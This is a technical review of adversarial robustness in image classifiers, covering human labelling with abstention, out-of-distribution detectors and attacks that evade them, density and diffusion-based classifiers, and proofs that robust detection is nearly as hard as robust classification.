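The images run from a CIFAR-10 photograph to coloured noise, and a ResNet-18 gives the original label with nearly 100% confidence throughout. Five people classified them and could answer "cannot tell". Each distance below has only 19 to 23 answers, so the shares are rough, but they show how much the result depends on the rule. The last row is a calculation that assumes people who couldn't tell would have guessed evenly among the ten classes, and that wrong answers are also spread evenly.

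| | Distance 5 | Distance 8 | Distance 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | 63% | 37% | 9% |
| Another class | 26% | 26% | 13% |
| "Cannot tell" | 11% | 37% | 78% |
| Verdict by most votes | Original label | Tie | Cannot tell |
| Verdict if 70% must agree | No verdict | No verdict | Cannot tell |
| Most votes, without "cannot tell" | Original label | Original label | Original label |

At distance 12, forced guesses would raise the original label's share of answers to about 17%, against roughly 9% for each other class. A few hundred answers would usually be enough to detect that lead. A large panel that couldn't abstain would therefore give a definite label to a picture that most people can't read, and the classifier's confident answer would count as correct. If the panel could answer "cannot tell", the same picture would count as a fooling image.

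Allowing people to abstain also has drawbacks. Borji's participants answered "cannot tell" for 7% of the unaltered photographs, which are legitimate inputs by any ordinary standard. That answer can also mean either that the picture contains no object or that the participant can't identify the object. Only the first meaning corresponds to the oracle's verdict $\bot$, so a panel meant to locate the edge of the legitimate inputs needs a separate option for each.

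Tramèr and colleagues required 70% of people to agree on a label for each altered digit, which avoids labels decided by a small margin. But this rule leaves many images without a label, and a benchmark that drops them will miss the cases where people and classifiers are most likely to differ.

A graded label records the share of people who gave each answer. At distance 8, it would be 37% for the original class, 37% for "cannot tell" and the rest for other classes, so a classifier that gave the original class 100% would be partly wrong. With such labels, one answer gradually replaces another, without a sharp boundary. Networks can learn them to some extent. When Wei and colleagues trained a network on their participants' answers, the rank correlation between its uncertainty about an image and the participants' disagreement rose from 0.08 to 0.74. However, the participants could choose only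 digits, so the network learned how people divide between a 3 and a 7, but not when they would stop seeing a digit.

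## Rejecting inputs in practice

A classifier that can refuse to label an input should refuse plain or optimised noise. A slightly perturbed photograph of a ship still shows a ship, so refusing it is a mistake, though usually a safer one than labelling it "frog". *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for rejecting such images unnecessarily, but researchers usually count these refusals as successes.

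Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and refuse those that score above a threshold. The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the probability that a random outside input gets a higher suspicion score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. A figure near zero means the detector almost always gives the familiar input the higher score.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest rule is to reject an input whenever the highest softmax probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2017 as a baseline for later methods. It works on any trained classifier, and *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) still describes it as widely used.

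How well a confidence threshold separates plain noise from real pictures depends on the network. Based on the confidences that Hein and colleagues measured on blurred noise, its AUROC is 99.8% for an MNIST network, 82.7% for a CIFAR-10 network and 67.2% for a CIFAR-100 network. On optimised noise, the AUROC is at most 3.5% for all three, because the networks are nearly always more confident in the noise than in a real picture. Raising the threshold would therefore reject the real pictures first. For perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC is 3.4%.

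Later methods use the scores $z_k$ before softmax discards their overall level. The best known is the energy score:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as −8, −9 and −10, but the first set has an energy of −2.4 and the second has an energy of 7.6, so a detector can treat the second input as more suspicious. On ImageNet, Gursoy and Mansard found that energy did better than the softmax baseline for two convolutional networks and worse for two transformers. For ViT-B/16, energy had an AUROC of 70.7% on unfamiliar photographs, and the baseline had 79.8%.

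### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their probability evenly across the classes when the input is noise. In their first method, half of every training batch is noise, and the loss for a noise image is the logarithm of the network's highest class probability, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable. Half of the noise images are training pictures with their pixels shuffled, and the other half consist of random pixel values. The researchers blur both kinds and stretch their contrast.

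The second method borrows from adversarial training. Before each update, it searches near each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and lowers the confidence there:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \; + \; \mathbb{E}_z\left[\,\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le 0.3} \; \max_k \, \log p_k(u)\right]$$

The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks, each trained in a different way.

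| Input | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Plain noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |

Training on noise lowers the network's confidence on plain noise to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. But its confidence on optimised noise remains very high. Worst-case training removes most of that confidence without reducing accuracy. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% for the ordinary network.

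Neither method changed the network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, and neither changed it much on photographs of classrooms or other ImageNet objects. House numbers were the exception. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on pictures whose structure resembles the training data, and a close-up of a painted digit looks less like a photograph of a horse than a photograph of a cow does.

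The drop to 0.633 on perturbed photographs is a side effect, because the network never saw such images in training. The drop is too small for a threshold to work. The AUROC is 51.2%, about the same as guessing.

The 0.112 comes from a stronger search than the one used in training, with 200 steps instead of 40, but the search started from the same kinds of noise and stayed within the same distance of 0.3. Networks trained this way can still be confident on other noise. Hein and colleagues tested random noise that they scaled up and then clipped to the image range. The CIFAR-10 network trained on worst-case noise was more than 95% confident on 3.4% of these inputs, and the network trained the same way on house numbers was that confident on 50.2%. Nguyen and colleagues had found a similar problem when they retrained digit networks on fooling images, because a new search could still find images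 that fooled each retrained network.

Other researchers use real photographs as the outside examples, a method known as outlier exposure. Gursoy and Mansard call such training highly effective when engineers can retrain the classifier and have outside images available. Both methods require someone to choose examples by guessing which outside inputs the classifier will receive.

### Models of what pictures are probable

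A density model estimates $p(x)$, the probability of the picture itself, and needs no outside examples. A detector can reject pictures to which the model assigns a low probability, much as Nguyen and colleagues suggested.

This remedy failed once generative models were good enough to test it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models can give higher probabilities to images from another dataset than to images from the one they were trained on. Models trained on CIFAR-10, for example, give higher probabilities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images get high probabilities whatever they show. A score that corrects for this bias did about as well as the best detectors of the time.

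One explanation is that the most probable pictures needn't be typical. Suppose a model treats the 3,072 values of a small colour picture as independent, each following a bell curve around mid-grey. Plain grey then has the highest density but practically never occurs. A picture drawn from this model looks like static, and its distance from plain grey is almost always close to $\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 55, standard deviations. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) built an outlier test on this idea in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, and argue from its success that a density model may be sound even where a test based on raw probability fails.

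Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) instead blame estimation error, meaning that the model's density is wrong in places. This seems the better explanation for house numbers. Nobody collecting photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle would have included a close-up of a house number, so the true density there should be practically zero, and a model that assigns such pictures a higher density than its own training data is wrong about them. A better test would fix a problem of typicality, but fixing estimation error requires a better model.

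Density models reject plain noise. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained models that estimate the density of each class separately, so the same model can classify a picture or reject it. The models easily identified random images as "non-image".

Perturbed photographs were harder to reject. Fetaya and colleagues attacked the classifier and the detector together in two ways. A gradient attack fooled both on 3% to 6% of CIFAR-10 pictures. The boundary attack starts from a real picture of another class and moves towards the target picture while keeping the wrong label. It succeeded on none of the MNIST digits but on 100% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, where the gradient attack alone would have made the detector look nearly secure.

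The difference between the datasets comes from how the model scores blends of two images. When the researchers faded one MNIST digit into another, the model assigned the blends far lower probability than real digits. It assigned CIFAR-10 blends higher probability than real photographs, so the attack could move an image from one class to another without entering a region that the detector rejects.

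The label also makes little difference to the log-density. A model of this kind uses on the order of 10,000 bits to describe a CIFAR-10 picture. The correct class gets 99.999% of the probability if the description under that class is only about 20 bits shorter than under each of the other nine. A model can therefore classify a photograph of a ship correctly and still give it almost the same log-density with the label "frog" as with the right label.

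### Why a nearly perfect model can still fail

Fetaya and colleagues also proved that even a nearly perfect density model may accept confident mistakes. In many dimensions, an attacker may often have such a mistake within reach even though these mistakes occupy a tiny part of the space, contrary to the intuition behind density models.

In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1.01 has a core of radius 1 that holds about one part in 19 trillion of its volume, yet every point in the ball is within 0.01 of the core. If the model is confidently wrong only in the core, testing random points in the ball will almost never reveal the fault, but an attacker can reach the core from any point in the ball with a step of at most 0.01.

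The proof uses two classes arranged in this way. However close the model's distribution is to the true one, by a standard measure, an attacker can move about half of all inputs by a small fixed distance to a point that the model misclassifies with confidence and assigns at least as high a probability as the original. The construction is artificial, and real photographs may be arranged more favourably. But the proof rules out a general guarantee that depends only on how well the model fits the data.

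### A classifier designed to admit ignorance

A class-by-class density model can still be overconfident about static. If static is extremely improbable under all ten classes but slightly less so under "3", dividing by the total gives "3" nearly all the probability. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, avoided this by adding a constant $\eta$ for every class. With $\ell_y(x)$ for the estimated log-probability of the picture under class $y$ and $\alpha$ for a scaling factor, the confidence is

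$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_{c} \left(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta\right)}.$$

When every exponential is much smaller than $\eta$, the ten classes get about 10% each. The researchers chose $\eta$ so that the median confidence on ordinary test digits was 0.9. They also tried the formula on standard networks, but it did not improve results on unrecognisable images. This is to be expected, because the constant helps only if the scores on such images are low, and an attacker chooses images that get high scores from a standard network.

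Schott and colleagues found it easy to produce unrecognisable images that the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues labels with high certainty. Making a network robust to perturbations of real digits therefore doesn't protect it against such images.

Studies differ on how much a density model hinders an attacker. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) found that generative classifiers took larger changes to fool when they modelled the images better, and larger changes still when the attack also had to evade the classifier's detector. The highest-confidence attacks left clearly visible noise. In contrast, the boundary attack on Fetaya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model succeeded with changes of at most 0.13 in Euclidean distance, which are too small for anyone to notice.

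### Ten detectors of perturbed images

Other researchers tried to detect perturbed images by some property that natural images lack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven recent papers and bypassed them all.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was present. Against an attacker who did know, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the images that evaded detection still looked identical to the originals.

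A network with an extra class for perturbed digits detected 98.5% of the attacks made without knowledge of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to a digit grew by only 10%, from a distance of 2.05 to 2.26.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. The detectors had learned to recognise traits of images made by particular attack programs, and another program could produce equally harmful images without those traits. This agrees with the earlier evidence that whether an image is adversarial depends on the model as well as the pixels. Carlini and Wagner also warned against testing only on MNIST, where several defences looked better than they did on CIFAR-10.

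### Averages and searches

A test set measures how often a detector fails on inputs chosen without that detector in mind, but an attacker can search for inputs that make it fail and needs to find only one.

Suppose a detector wrongly accepts one random noise image in a million. A test on 10,000 such images would almost certainly find no errors. But nearly all of the 10^7398 possible CIFAR-sized images are noise, so the detector accepts about 10^7392 of them. An attacker doesn't have to draw a million random images to find one. The detector's score is usually a smooth function of the pixels, like a classifier's, so the attacker can use its gradient to choose which pixels to change.

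Enlarging the test set would hardly help. Ten million random images would reveal about ten of the failures, and training on those ten would not fix the rest. It is more useful to search for inputs that fool the finished detector, but even that gives only an upper limit on robustness, since a better search may find more failures.

### Current benchmarks

Most researchers now use OpenOOD, a shared collection of test sets and programs, to compare detectors. For an ImageNet classifier, it includes two sets of photographs that resemble ImageNet but show other classes, and three that differ more, such as close-ups of textures. All five sets consist of photographs, so a good score doesn't measure how well a detector rejects static or evolved patterns.

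Gursoy and Mansard ran 16 detectors on four ImageNet classifiers in this way. On unfamiliar photographs, the best detector, CADRef, averaged an AUROC of 87.1%, a modest improvement on the 82.3% of the 2017 softmax baseline. They then tested the detectors on ImageNet photographs altered by ten attacks, most of them with a bound of 4/255. The attacks were designed only to fool the classifier, not to evade the detector.

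Their own detector, TriScore, combines an energy score with two signs of instability: how small a change to the network's internal features would alter the label, and how much the probabilities change when the picture is flipped or cropped. It had the highest average AUROC on the altered photographs for all four classifiers. In a separate test on 2,000 photographs per classifier, Gursoy and Mansard attacked the classifier and TriScore together. The last two columns give the share of photographs that the classifier mislabelled and TriScore accepted, at a threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary photographs.

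| Classifier | AUROC on altered photographs, softmax | Same, TriScore | Mislabelled and accepted, attack on classifier only | Same, attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.6% | 62.1% | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 61.4% | 72.0% | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.4% | 63.1% | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 60.0% | 65.9% | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T has the lowest rate when the attacker ignores the detector and the highest when the attacker takes it into account, so the ranking from the first test doesn't hold in the second. Gursoy and Mansard say that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it. The images made to evade only TriScore also evaded five older detectors at least 99% of the time.

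The second attack tries both to change the label and to lower the suspicion score, and the attacker must tune how much weight to give each. With too much weight on the suspicion score, the success rate fell to between 15% and 24%, so a tester who had tried only that setting would have reported that the detector was robust.

These attacks all started from ImageNet photographs. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, also altered out-of-distribution images to make them look familiar to a CIFAR-10 network. The AUROC of the softmax baseline was 57.8% with a bound of 2/255, 25.1% at 4/255 and 3.8% at 8/255. The energy score's AUROC at 8/255 was 3.2%.

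Their remedy, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of the input and takes the median of the copies' scores. Inputs that already look familiar get a bonus if the scores vary little. This raised the AUROC at 8/255 to between 51% and 59%, depending on the underlying score, which is well above 3.8% but still close to guessing. The attack in these experiments followed the gradient of the underlying score, not of ROSS itself, so an attack on the complete detector could lower the figures further.

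### Classifiers built from diffusion models

Diffusion models are the strongest candidates so far for the generative classifier that Nguyen and colleagues had in mind. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that someone has added to a picture, and many such models can take a class name as a hint. To classify a picture, one adds noise to it at many levels and has the model predict that noise with each class as the hint. The class with the smallest average error $e_y(x)$ wins. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turn the errors into probabilities with a softmax:

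$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-e_y(x))}{\sum_{c} \exp(-e_c(x))}$$

On 512 CIFAR-10 test pictures, this classifier had an accuracy of 93.6% without an attack and 35.9% under attack at 8/255. Chen and colleagues then added a step before classification that moves the picture, by up to 8/255 per value, towards pictures that the diffusion model finds more probable. Accuracy under attack rose to 75.7%, and accuracy without an attack fell to 89.9%. With so few test pictures, the margin of error is almost 4 percentage points, so the result can't be distinguished from the 75.28% achieved by the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench.

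The classifier's main advantage is that its training didn't target a particular attack. Against an attack that shifts pixels sideways instead of changing their values, it kept 89.5% accuracy, while a leading network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes fell to 2.9%.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that an ideal diffusion classifier would be 100% robust. That result is weaker than it sounds, because their ideal model is fitted to both the training and the test pictures. It compares each altered picture with stored examples that include the unaltered original, which is nearly always the closest match.

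They attacked the complete system. Computing the exact gradient, the strongest option, took too much memory for the full five-step version, so they compared it with the usual approximation on a one-step version. The exact gradient gave 69.5% and the approximation 69.9%. An attack that also tried to keep the picture probable did no better.

Caution is warranted because earlier robustness figures for diffusion models fell under closer testing. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean a picture before an ordinary network classifies it. Chen and colleagues lowered its robust accuracy from 71.3% to 44.5% with a better attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a further drop to 16.8% when evaluators controlled the randomness in such models.

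*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024) proves that a version of the diffusion classifier keeps the correct label on more than 70% of CIFAR-10 images under any change of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance. The guarantee covers only inputs within that distance of those images.

Generative classifiers also resemble people in relying more on shape than on texture. When a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, people classify it by shape about 96% of the time. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports 99% for a classifier built from the image generator Imagen, 93% for one built from Stable Diffusion, and 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

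Diffusion models have not replaced adversarial training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal features of diffusion models and found that they were fairly robust and needed little computation, but were still less robust than the best adversarially trained networks. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training.

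The softmax in the formula can give high confidence to an input that belongs to no class, because it depends only on the differences between the classes' errors. A diffusion model may predict the noise badly with every class as the hint, but if the error for "frog" is lower than each of the other nine by 7, the classifier is still 99% confident in "frog". A constant like the one Schott and colleagues used could prevent this if the model's errors are larger on static than on photographs. The main experiments by Chen and colleagues use only photographs and altered photographs, so they don't test whether a search starting from static could find an image with small errors and no visible object.

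## Whether finding the boundary is as hard as classification

Researchers build detectors partly because refusing an altered picture seems easier than labelling it correctly. Attackers have bypassed most detectors, so either the designs were poor or the task is harder than it seems. Two proofs suggest that the task is hard, because a good enough solution would already contain a good classifier. One proof is about distances between images and the other about detectors, and "as hard" means something different in each.

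### A distance that contains a classifier

Under a distance aligned with the oracle, every image in $x$'s class is closer to $x$ than any image outside that class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

The proof assumes an aligned distance and one correctly labelled image $\alpha_k$ for each class $k$. A new image gets the label of the nearest stored one:

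$$f(x) = \arg\min_k \; \text{dist}(x, \alpha_k)$$

Suppose $x$ is a 7. The stored 7 has the same class as $x$ and the other nine stored digits don't, so by alignment the stored 7 is the nearest. The same argument works for every $x$, so $f$ never makes a mistake, and ten stored digits could replace the 60,000 training images of MNIST, even if the ten were badly written.

Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us an aligned distance, which is 0 if the classifier gives two images the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

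Both conversions take little computation. One takes ten distance calculations per image and the other takes two runs of the classifier, so here "as hard" covers computing time as well as data. But an aligned distance doesn't have to measure how much a picture has changed. The 0-or-1 distance doesn't, and under it a perturbation bound of 0.5 would let an attacker use any image of the class.

### Would a local distance be enough?

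Alignment must hold for every image in the space, which is more than a perfect classifier needs. For example, if class A lies below 5 on a line and class B lies above it, ordinary distance isn't aligned, because 4 is closer to 6, in class B, than to 0, in class A. Yet a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses this distance and stores 0 and 10 labels every point correctly. If the distance were aligned, any one example of each class would be enough. With ordinary distance, a classifier that stored 4 and 10 would label 6 as A.

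A perturbation bound needs much less than alignment. For each labelled picture $x$ in a dataset, it needs a radius $r(x)$ within which the correct label stays the same:

$$\text{dist}(x, x') \le r(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{O}(x') = \mathcal{O}(x)$$

Ordinary distance on the line meets this condition, with a radius just under 1 at the point 4 and just under 5 at the point 0. The distance between two images of the same class doesn't matter.

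A local distance of this kind determines the label only for images within $r$ of a labelled one. A new photograph is usually far from every labelled image, so the distance doesn't turn one example per class into a classifier. Covering the space with labelled neighbourhoods would take an astronomical number of examples. The lemma therefore doesn't rule out a local distance that is good enough to check a benchmark. Someone checking a benchmark also has an advantage over a classifier, because they have the original picture and its label and only need to decide whether the altered version still shows the same thing.

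The problem becomes difficult again if the radius has to be exact, because finding the largest safe $r(x)$ requires knowing the correct labels of the pictures around $x$. The lemma is irrelevant to how hard it is to find a smaller but still useful radius, which is an empirical question.

### From a detector to a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved a result about detectors that holds for ordinary pixel distances. The result needs only the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one picture to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

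A detector $g$ outputs either a class or a refusal, $\bot$. It is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on a picture $x$ with label $y$ if

$$g(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad g(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ for every } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x, \hat{x}) \le \varepsilon.$$

The first condition excludes a detector that refuses everything. A classifier can't refuse, so to be robust on $x$ it must give the label $y$ to every picture within the bound.

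The theorem turns a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ into a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ on at least the same share of pictures. On an input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it refuses, search all the pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that picture.
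3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ and an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it refuses, the search can't come back empty, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different picture $x'$ first, but

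$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

so the label of $x'$ must also be $y$.

For example, let class A have one real example at 0 on a line and class B one at 10. The detector labels points within 1 of either example and rejects everything else. It is robust at a distance of 8, since an attacker who starts from 0 can reach at most 8, which the detector still rejects. The derived classifier searches within 4 of its input. Given 4, it searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted points only between 0 and 1, and answers A. Given 6, it searches from 2 to 10 and answers B. Given 5, it finds both 1 and 9, so its answer depends on which it finds first. The theorem does not cover this case, because 5 is more than 4 away from both examples.

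A better proof couldn't remove the halving. A detector that accepts only the points 0 and 10 is robust at every distance below 10, but no classifier can be robust at a distance of 5 on both points, because the point 5 would need both labels.

### Error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares the construction to a standard method of decoding messages. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the digits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither of these codewords. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearer codeword, which works only if one digit flipped. If 000 becomes 001, the receiver recovers 000, but if it becomes 011, the receiver decodes it as 111.

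In the analogy with error-correcting codes, an unaltered photograph is a codeword, the attack is the noise, and the detector is the test for a valid codeword. But engineers choose codewords that are far apart and design codes that can be decoded quickly. Photographs aren't spaced by design, and nobody has a fast, reliable way to find the nearest image that the detector accepts.

### Fourteen published detectors

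The theorem lets researchers compare claims about detectors with the better-tested results for classifiers. Tramèr imagines one defence that labels 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under any change up to 4/255, and another that can also refuse to label a picture and reaches 90% at 8/255. Most researchers would have doubted the first claim, because the best real classifier at the time reached about 79% at 4/255. The second claim implies the first if computing time is ignored.

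He applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave a detector's error rates, he added the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary mistakes to estimate an upper bound on its robust error. A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had rates of up to 20%, 19% and 5% for changes of up to 4.0 in straight-line distance, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of reached a robust accuracy of 10% at a distance of 2.0.

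The table gives seven of the comparisons.

| Data | Bound for the detector, $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy implied by its results | Best classifier at $\varepsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.9 ($\ell_2$) | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 ($\ell_2$) | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 ($\ell_2$) | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | at least 76% | 30% |
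| ImageNet | 26/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | at least 7% | 5% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | at least 30% | 55% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier better than any known, yet none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which fits most of them, but one was ahead by only 2 points and another by 7. Classifiers have improved since 2022, so the smallest gaps may have closed.

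The MNIST claim is the easiest to reject. A distance of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker can replace the picture with a different digit.

Most of the papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of those detectors. The audit alone doesn't prove any claim false, because a detector could be a breakthrough.

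Detectors with mathematical guarantees fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr found reached 39% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. With both bounds doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Because these figures are proven, weak attacks can't inflate them. However, Tramèr considers this comparison less meaningful than the others, because unlimited computing power would probably allow better certificates.

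### Data, but not computing time

The search in the second step is too large to do exhaustively. For a detector with a bound of 8/255, the classifier has to search changes of up to 4 steps in either direction for each of 3,072 values, which gives $9^{3072}$ pictures, or about $10^{2931}$. A gradient search might find an accepted picture quickly, and its label would then be right, because the proof covers every accepted picture in range. But the search might also fail when an accepted picture exists, so nobody can run the derived classifier reliably.

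The classifier built from the detector needs no more training data than the detector, since it uses the finished detector and adds only a search. So in terms of data, robust detection is as hard as robust classification at half the distance, but not necessarily in terms of computing time.

Any limit on what classifiers can learn from data therefore applies to detectors at twice the distance. If no classifier can be robust at $\varepsilon$, no detector can be robust at $2\varepsilon$. (Tramèr's paper has $\varepsilon/2$ here, which looks like a slip. On the line, no classifier is robust at 5, but a detector can be robust at any distance below 10.)

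Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), proved one such limit. In their task, each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, and a single labelled example is enough to classify 99% of new points correctly. For robustness to changes of up to $\varepsilon$ per coordinate, the number of examples $n$ has to satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{c\,\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

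for some constant $c$. With fewer examples, every learning method does about as badly as guessing. The extra data isn't always necessary, though. In a second task, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, rounding each coordinate removes the perturbation and one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

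Computational limits on robust classification don't carry over to detection in the same way. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) constructed tasks in which an ordinary classifier is easy to learn, but no feasible algorithm can learn a robust one, even though a few examples contain enough information for one. One construction rests on a cryptographic assumption, and the other covers algorithms that use only statistical averages of the data, as most known methods do. A detector for such a task might still be easy to learn. The classifier built from it using the theorem would take too long to run, so it wouldn't contradict the hardness result.

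How convincing the audit is thus depends on whether extra computing at test time could make classifiers much more robust. If it could, a detector's high score would imply only that an impractical robust classifier exists, which would be less surprising. Tramèr doubts that it could. Adversarially trained classifiers already label all the perturbed CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly, but Schmidt and colleagues got only 47% accuracy on perturbed test pictures, so classifiers seem to need more data. He sets aside tasks like those of Bubeck and colleagues as unnatural, reasoning that some efficient process must exist because people recognise pictures quickly and robustly.

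In the cryptographic task of Bubeck and colleagues, a fast robust classifier exists, but learning it from examples is computationally infeasible. They also proved that if some classifier in a family of $N$ candidates is robust, the number of examples needed to find a good one grows only with $\log N$. This is evidence against a shortage of data as the general explanation for adversarial examples.

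Experiments so far mostly support Tramèr's argument. Croce and colleagues (2022) tested defences that do extra computing on each input, and found that none beat a fixed classifier under attacks designed for those defences. The diffusion classifier that first moves a picture towards more probable pictures uses a rough version of the search in the second step, and it only matched the best adversarially trained network.

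### From a classifier back to a detector

The reverse construction builds a detector from a classifier $f$ that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$. The detector labels an input only if $f$ gives the same label to every picture within $\varepsilon/2$ of it, and otherwise rejects the input. Suppose it accepts an altered picture $\hat{x}$, within $\varepsilon$ of the original $x$, with a wrong label. Then $f$ gives that wrong label to everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, including the point halfway between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. That point is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, so $f$ isn't robust on $x$.

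Tramèr states this theorem for any distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two pictures. The usual pixel distances provide one, though the 0-or-1 distance from the earlier lemma doesn't, and the theorem fails for it. Under that distance, a perfect classifier is robust at 0.5, but no detector can be robust at 1, because every real picture of another class is within distance 1.

This direction is easier to approximate, because an ordinary attack already looks for a nearby picture with a different label. But a failed search is now dangerous, because it makes the detector accept an input it should have refused. In the first construction, a failed search leaves the classifier to guess.

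The detector also rejects unaltered pictures near the boundary of $f$, so its accuracy on unaltered pictures is only the robust accuracy of $f$. A detector built from the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench would be robust at 16/255, but would label only 75.28% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 93.6% for the model itself.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) uses a similar selective classifier and adds a way to reduce refusals by training further classifiers, each on the pictures where all the earlier ones fail to be robust. If at least one classifier is robust on a picture, that classifier's selective version will label every allowed perturbation of the picture.

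On the line, a classifier that splits the classes at 5 and is robust at distance 4 gives a detector that refuses everything between 1 and 9, much as the original detector did. But the original also refused the point 1,000, which the new detector labels B because it checks only whether an input is close to the boundary between A and B. The equivalence concerns altered versions of real pictures, so a detector can meet its robustness requirement and still accept inputs that belong to no class.

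### When refusals have a cost

In Tramèr's definition, a detector may refuse any altered picture without penalty, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that this can hide a detector's sensitivity to tiny changes. An MNIST detector called CCAT refused only 1.82% of unaltered digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% at a bound of 0.4. But for 99.3% of the digits, it refused some version altered by no more than 0.02. An attacker could make such a detector refuse almost every digit with changes that nobody would notice.

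They therefore required correct labels for all changes up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the bound, and allowed refusals only for larger ones. Their detector refuses every input within $\delta\varepsilon$ of the boundary of a two-class classifier. They proved that its error is no higher than the robust error of that classifier at the distance

$$\varepsilon' = \max\{(\alpha + \delta)\,\varepsilon, \; (1 - \delta)\,\varepsilon\}.$$

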